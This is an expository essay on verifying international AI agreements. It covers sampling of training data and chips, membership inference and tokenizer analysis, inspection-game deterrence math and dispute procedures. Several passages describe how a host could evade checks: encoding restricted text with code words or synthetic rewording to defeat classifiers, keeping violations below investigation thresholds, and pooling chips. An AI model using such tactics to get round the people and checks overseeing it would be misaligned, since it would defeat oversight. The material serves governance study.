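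Near-copies make a sample less informative when the inspector reads whole files. A file may hold hundreds of slightly different pages from one website, and like chips from the same rack, together they provide little more evidence than one would. The inspector can allow for this with a cluster bootstrap, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies to reviews of the same paper. A program repeatedly redraws whole groups of related items from the sample, recalculates the estimate each time and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error.

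Near-copies also make it possible to search for known texts. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) indexed the full training corpus of an open model and measured how many of a document's 13-token sequences appeared anywhere in it, in order to find documents that the model had not trained on. An inspector could use such an index to look up a list of restricted papers, and would find even a single copy among 10 billion documents unless it had been translated or thoroughly reworded.

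A classifier can cope with some rewording. O'Brien and colleagues worried that dangerous knowledge might appear in lectures, news or exam questions, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and trained their classifier on the results. Deliberate disguise is harder to detect. A host could replace key terms with code words, or encode whole articles and teach the model the code elsewhere in the data. If the classifier flags encoded articles no more often than ordinary text, Se equals 1 − Sp, the denominator of the correction is zero, and the scan provides no information. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on language models that check other AI systems for mistakes, makes the general point that a near-zero reading from an insensitive checker is almost no evidence about the true rate.

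Encoded text looks strange, so an inspector could have a language model rank documents by how unpredictable they are, read the most unpredictable ones, and require the host to explain or remove any that nobody can read. Fluent text with a few code words would probably pass this check.

Synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, add two difficulties. A host can use a model to turn one restricted paper into a thousand textbook passages that share no long sequences with it, so only a check of the content would catch them. If the rule limits synthetic text whatever its content, the inspector may not be able to tell by reading which documents a model wrote. The host would have to keep the prompts and the model so that the inspector could regenerate a sample.

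It can be unclear whether a synthetic document should count as restricted. O'Brien and colleagues had a model write false versions of biology papers, hoping that training on them would suppress the real knowledge. Further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores instead, perhaps because any biology-like text helped them guess. A rule that exempted false information would therefore need care.

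### Reading the sample in confidence

Few hosts would hand over their training data, which may include trade secrets, licensed books and personal information. But a sample of 3,000 documents is only 0.00003 percent of the corpus, and reviewers can read it on the host's premises. The two sides draw the sample jointly. The host then opens the selected documents in a closed room, where a computer checks each one against the host's commitment. At three minutes a document, five reviewers would finish in about four working days, and they would take away their counts but none of the text.

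A full scan needs more protection, because the inspector also has to keep its classifier secret. If the host learns exactly how the classifier works, it can write its next data set to avoid detection. Both sides could load their files into a trusted cluster like the one in Shavit's design. The inspector would commit to the program and its threshold beforehand, so that it couldn't adjust them to make the host look guilty. The cluster would release only a few agreed numbers, such as how many documents it flagged and how many of those the reviewers confirmed. Detailed results for many small categories could reveal how the host mixes its data, which is valuable to competitors.

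The list of flagged documents is itself dangerous because it puts the most harmful texts in the corpus in one place. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out as a precaution. An inspectorate should have the cluster erase the list once both sides have signed the results, and keep only the fingerprints of any disputed documents.

### Evidence from the model and its tokenizer

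If a host refuses access to its training data, the inspector could look for traces of the data in the model. A membership-inference test is meant to show whether a particular document was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts the document's text. Researchers measure the test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

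Recent results are poor. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. One of the best methods, Zlib, compares the model's predictions with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Its average AUC was 0.78 on data from the middle phase of training, which included easily detected maths problems, but only 0.59 on data from the first and largest phase. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no method did significantly better than guessing on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

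If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.59 means that a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would detect only about 2 percent of training documents. Averaging over many documents helps in principle. With 1,000 articles from a suspect collection and 1,000 comparable ones that the host certainly didn't use, the difference in average scores would be about seven times its standard error.

Comparable articles are hard to find. When Shi and colleagues used training and outside documents that differed in other ways, the AUC changed by up to 0.42. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a program separated training recordings from test recordings with an AUC of 0.998 without using the model, because the recordings sounded different. The memorisation test by Choi and colleagues is more reliable because it compares versions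 of the model saved before and after it trained on a document.

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can reveal broad proportions. Most developers build it by byte-pair encoding. Starting from single bytes, a program finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, merges it into one token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges records which pairs were most common at each stage. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, work backwards from this order. If α_i is the share of category i, and c_i(x) is how often pair x occurs in sample text from that category after the earlier merges, then the pair m that the program merged next must satisfy

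Σ α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ α_i c_i(x) for every other pair x

Thousands of merges give a great many such conditions, and a computer finds the shares that fit them best.

In tests on tokenizers whose training data were known, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and just over 1 point for mixtures of five kinds of English text and code. When the sample text came from a different kind of source than the tokenizer's training data, the error for ten languages rose about a hundredfold, to nearly 2 points. The method could therefore check a declaration that a third of the text is Chinese, but is much too coarse to check a category that makes up 0.1 percent.

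A tokenizer's merge list reflects the data used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23 percent of the data behind the tokenizer of Meta's first LLaMA model, whereas Meta had reported 4.5 percent for the model. For Llama 3, Meta took the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, so those merges reflect OpenAI's choice of text rather than Meta's.

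## Inspecting a host that adapts, and acting on a discrepancy

A factory that tests a sample of its light bulbs can assume that its sampling plan doesn't affect which bulbs are faulty. An inspector of chips or documents can't assume this about defects, because the host decides where they go and may have read the plan. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, treat this as the difference between quality control and an inspection game, a mathematical model in which the inspected party acts strategically.

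### Planning for the worst placement

Suppose the hypothetical state keeps its 100,000 H100s at ten sites, with 10,000 at each, and 1,000 chips are missing. The inspector has time for 300 checks and makes 50 at each of the five sites near an airport and 10 at each of the five remote ones.

| Where the 1,000 chips are missing | Detection, 50 or 10 checks per site | Detection, 30 checks per site |
|---|---|---|
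| 100 at every site | 95% | 95% |
| All at one site near an airport | 99.5% | 96% |
| All at one remote site | 65% | 96% |

If the host picked one site at random, the first plan would catch it 82 percent of the time on average. But a host that knows the plan picks a remote site, so the plan is only as good as its 65 percent. The even plan works equally well against a host that has read it, because the protection comes from the inspector's random draw and not from luck in where the defects are. (The stratified plan for unequal chips has the same property, since a host gains almost nothing by splitting a violation between strata.)

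The host can also choose how to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a verification system is therefore about as good as its weakest part. If sampling would expose missing chips 95 percent of the time, but two years of random visits to buildings would find a secret site only 7 percent of the time, a host will build the secret site, and raising the 95 percent to 99 won't change that. There are exceptions, such as when the kind of cheating that is harder to detect is much more expensive, or when the host can combine small violations of several kinds.

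### When cheating stops paying

Game theorists took up arms inspections in the early 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban. The simplest game, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out for arms control in general, has no series at all. The host either complies, which is worth 0 to it, or cheats. Undetected cheating gains it b, and detection costs it c. With a detection probability of p, cheating is worth on average

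(1 − p) × b − p × c

The host complies when this is no more than zero, which means

p ≥ b / (b + c)

If b = 1 and c = 9, a detection probability of 10 percent is enough. To have a 10 percent chance of finding one of 1,000 missing chips among 100,000, the inspector needs 11 checks instead of 300.

That result depends on a modest gain and a heavy penalty:

| Gain (b) | Cost of detection (c) | Detection probability needed | Checks if 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing |
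|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 11 |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 69 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% | 239 |
| 99 | 9 | 92% | 248 |
| 999 | 9 | 99% | 470 |

In the third row the gain is as small as in the first, but the other parties would do little more than complain. In the last row the host believes that a secret training run would give it a decisive lead over its rivals.

The number of checks stays manageable even then, so deterrence is limited by violations that the inspector's methods can't detect, not by sampling. If there is a 20 percent chance that all of the host's fakes pass the test, detection can't rise above 80 percent, and the host complies only if its gain is at most four times the penalty. If the host can build a secret site with a 7 percent risk of discovery, the inspector can't reach even the 10 percent detection in the first row.

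Avenhaus and Krieger say that inspectors can often estimate b and c only very roughly or not at all, although in this kind of game only the ratio matters. The ratio also differs from state to state. When IAEA administrators wanted to use one detection probability for every state, the American statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a state that expects to gain a ninth of what it risks, but deterring a state that expects to gain nine times what it risks takes a 90 percent chance. If a treaty treats the two states alike, inspectors have to inspect both at the higher rate.

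Part of the penalty can come from losing the agreement itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a treaty is more stable the more it reduces the probability of a catastrophe that would harm both sides, because a state that abandons it gives up that protection. A government that doesn't take the danger seriously will consider only the sanctions.

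Inspectorates respond to incentives too. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, checking 5 percent of passengers is enough to remove the gain from fare-dodging. But if everyone pays, the ticket inspectors bring in no fines and look like a waste of money. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. If the city then cuts the checks, passengers stop paying. A treaty inspectorate with ten years of clean results would face the same pressure on its budget. The remedy proposed in the literature is to announce an inspection rate and commit to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection Games* (1995). The inspector can publish the rate as long as it keeps secret which items will be drawn for inspection.

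### Small violations and pooled chips

A host can adapt by keeping each violation too small to investigate. Honest counts are often off by a few chips, because a technician has replaced one and not yet logged it. Suppose the random error at each of the ten sites has a standard deviation of 5 chips a month, and the inspector investigates only discrepancies above 15, writing off smaller ones and correcting the registry to match the count. A host could then remove 10 chips a month from every site, and the discrepancy would exceed 15 only when chance errors added to it. After a year the host would have 1,200 chips, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under three weeks.

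The reply is to add up the discrepancies that the inspector has written off. Honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel. Over 120 monthly site counts their total has a standard deviation of

5 × √120 ≈ 55

so a total shortfall of 1,200 can't be chance. This works only if the honest errors really are independent and centred on zero. A registry that logs removals promptly and replacements late would show a growing shortfall at an honest site.

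Firms can also pool their chips. Suppose the state's 100,000 H100s belong to 100 firms with 1,000 each. If one firm put all its chips into a forbidden run, a single check there would expose it, provided the chip had logged the run. If every firm instead lends 10 chips, an inspector who audits only one firm needs 259 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a chip that took part. Shavit considers this especially likely between states, since a government could force its companies to contribute. He proposes treating all the owners as one, so the usual 300 checks cover the whole stock, however the firms divide the run.

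This approach makes the lot larger. If firms in several countries can pool their chips, the lot becomes the world's stock, which is why Shavit expects the approach to be feasible only for the largest training runs. It also fails if some of the chips are in a state that hasn't joined the agreement.

### Cheating after the inspectors leave

An easier option for a host that can count visits is to wait until the last one is over, then cheat without risk. Dresher introduced a sequential game that models this, in which the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution covering hosts that cheat repeatedly, with a different reward each time, for example by stealing nuclear material until they have enough for a bomb. The best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how often the host has already succeeded, which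 is useful because the inspector wouldn't know that.

Suppose an inspector has one visit in twelve months, the penalty is nine times the gain from cheating, and a violation can be detected only in the month it happens. The formula then gives a probability of 1/21 for a visit in each of the first eleven months and 10/21 for a visit in the twelfth. This schedule is the best possible but still isn't good enough, because a host that waits for the visit and then cheats will succeed 11 times in 21 without any risk.

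An inspectorate can avoid this by not fixing the number of visits. If it makes a separate random draw each month, with slightly more than a 10 percent chance of a visit, the host faces the same risk in June whether or not inspectors came in May. With b = 1 and c = 9, the host would then expect to lose by cheating in any month. The average is only about 1.2 visits a year, but the budget has to be flexible because about 28 percent of years would have no visit and one year in 40 would have four or more.

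Many violations last longer than a month, and for these the relevant measure is how long they go undetected. Avenhaus analyses a facility with a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one interim inspection. Suppose the interim inspection detects any violation under way and never raises a false alarm. If the host can see the visit, the inspectors' best date is the middle of the year, and a host that starts either on 1 January or just after the visit goes undetected for six months. If the host can't see the visit, perhaps because the inspector reads a sealed camera from a distance, a random date reduces the longest average time the host can go undetected to 37 percent of the year, or about four and a half months.

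*Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the period within which inspectors must detect a violation. For a run of 10^24 FLOP on a thousand H100s, it would have to be less than 23 days. Firmware logs make this short deadline less of a problem because inspectors can use them to check for past runs. A chip that took part in a forbidden run in April can still hold that run's fingerprint in June, so starting the run just after a visit delays detection but doesn't prevent it.

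### Leaving openly with the declared stock

A host may also expel the inspectors and openly start a forbidden training run on chips that it has declared correctly for years. Seals and cameras would reveal this within hours, but the formula b/(b + c) no longer applies, because it holds only if detection takes away the gain. A host that leaves openly keeps the gain, so it benefits from leaving whenever b, the value of the finished model, is larger than the penalty the other parties can impose.

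How much the other parties can do depends on how long the training run takes. The state's 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within six hours, before any government could respond. A run of Grok 4's size would take nearly four months, long enough for the other parties to impose sanctions, stop chip exports or restart their own programmes.

The time to respond shrinks as stocks grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop developing more capable AI but computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it breaks the pause at the beginning, but only 5.7 months if it does so two years later. The model assumes these advances are secret, so the other side must also discover them before it can respond. In the main example, the monitoring needed to deter them becomes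 too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These numbers come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they aren't forecasts.

More inspections won't help if a party openly leaves the agreement. The parties can cap the declared stocks, keep them roughly equal so that leaving gives nobody a head start, and agree in advance on how they will respond. A cap would have to be extremely low to protect the draft treaty's ceiling. For a run of 10^24 FLOP to take at least 60 days, a host could have no more than about 390 H100s.

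### Is one caught chip enough?

The idea of a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to keep appearing compliant, comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell sought protocols more efficient than those designed to stop every attack. Their protocols guarantee that an attempt to cheat is discovered with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor. In one of them, a party prepares several encrypted copies of a program, and the other party checks all but one, chosen at random. The deterrence factor is 1/2 with two copies and 9/10 with ten. This is sampling inspection applied to software, so cheating can still succeed, and sometimes will if the gain is large enough for a party to take the risk.

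A host that uses 1,000 chips in a forbidden run has to keep all of them out of the sample, because the inspector needs to find only one. Shavit builds his whole design on this advantage for the inspector.

But this assumes that everyone will recognise the one caught instance as cheating. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol accuse a party only if it actually cheated. Mathematics can provide that guarantee, but a physical inspection can't, because a discrepancy can also have an innocent cause. An empty slot may mean that the host diverted a chip or that a technician forgot to log a repair, and a fingerprint may fail to match because of a forged transcript or a faulty memory cell.

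If the host can pass off some of its violations as errors, the detection probability in the formula has to be multiplied by the chance that others accept the finding as proof. Suppose the inspector has a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip, but the host can explain away nine findings in ten at no cost. The effective probability is

0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 percent

which is below the 10 percent needed when b = 1 and c = 9. An excellent sample would then fail to deter even a host with little to gain.

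The finding also has to convince outsiders. In the original version of covert security, the victim knows that the other party cheated but can't prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends it so that the victim also receives a certificate to publish. A chip's signed log could serve the same purpose in a treaty. An empty slot has no such log, so the inspector has to rely on photographs and the signed inspection record.

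### What to do after a mismatch

Suppose that 0.1 percent of honest chips fail the inspection because of misreadings, breakdowns or clerical mistakes. If a single failure counts as a violation, an inspector who samples 300 chips will accuse an honest host about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.999^300). With monthly inspections, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 97 percent. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes that avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest.

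False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less attractive. If a false alarm has probability α and costs the host f, the condition that Avenhaus derives becomes, in the notation used here,

p ≥ (b + αf) / (b + c)

With b = 1 and α = 0.26, the detection probability needed rises from 10 to 33 percent if the other parties punish a false alarm as severely as a real violation (f = c = 9).

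The inspector could tolerate one failure and raise the alarm at the second. For the same 300 checks, this cuts false alarms to 3.7 percent, but the chance of catching a host with 1,000 missing chips falls from 96 to 84 percent. It is better to treat the first failure as a reason to look further:

| Rule | Honest host accused | Host with 1,000 missing chips accused | Average checks on an honest host |
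|---|---|---|---|
| 300 checks, alarm at one failure | 26% | 96% | 300 |
| 300 checks, alarm at two | 3.7% | 84% | 300 |
| 430 checks, alarm at two | 7% | 95% | 430 |
| 300 checks; after any failure, 1,000 more, alarm at five among these | 0.1% | 95% | about 560 |

The last rule nearly eliminates false accusations without giving up detection. An honest host will have about one failure among the 1,000 additional chips, while the cheating host will have about 11. A full procedure could have five steps:

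1. The inspector repeats the test on the chip that failed, if possible with different equipment. If half of the failures are one-time misreadings, this alone reduces false alarms in a sample of 300 from 26 to 14 percent.
2. If the failure persists, the two sides draw the larger sample. All movement of chips remains frozen in the meantime.
3. The host explains each failure within a fixed time, and the inspector tests the explanation. A repair request, for instance, should be older than the draw.
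4. If chips are still missing, the inspector asks for a challenge inspection at places where they might be.
5. The inspector reports to the parties.

The pattern of the failures helps in the third step. Misreadings and forgotten repairs should turn up at every site and among all kinds of chips. If nearly all the failures are among the newest chips at one site, an honest explanation has to account for that. One possibility is a faulty delivery, which the manufacturer can confirm.

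The fourth step needs a legal right that is already in force. Baker cites the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a warning. It would let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event that its sensors detect, but it is not on course to take effect. A host may also refuse the visit. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do, but a host may be protecting a military secret in the building that is unrelated to chips. If a host refuses, a treaty could require it to offer other evidence, such as the building's electricity records or a visit to part of the building.

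Even an inspector who is certain that chips are missing may not know who took them. The government may have ordered their removal, a company may have sold them for profit, or employees may have replaced them with replicas. These cases call for different responses, because sanctions against a government that was deceived would punish the wrong party. The government's next actions are some evidence, since a deceived government has reason to open its customs records and help find the chips, though a guilty one might do the same and blame a company.

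The final report should therefore keep the findings separate from judgements about intent. It can state how many chips the inspector tested, how many failed twice, what the host said about each, and how often an honest host would produce such a result. For instance, an honest host would have five or more failures in the second sample about once in 270 samples. The governments have to decide whether that justifies sanctions, and they will probably disagree. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ambiguous findings, attribution and enforcement among the broader problems for verification, but says they may be manageable.
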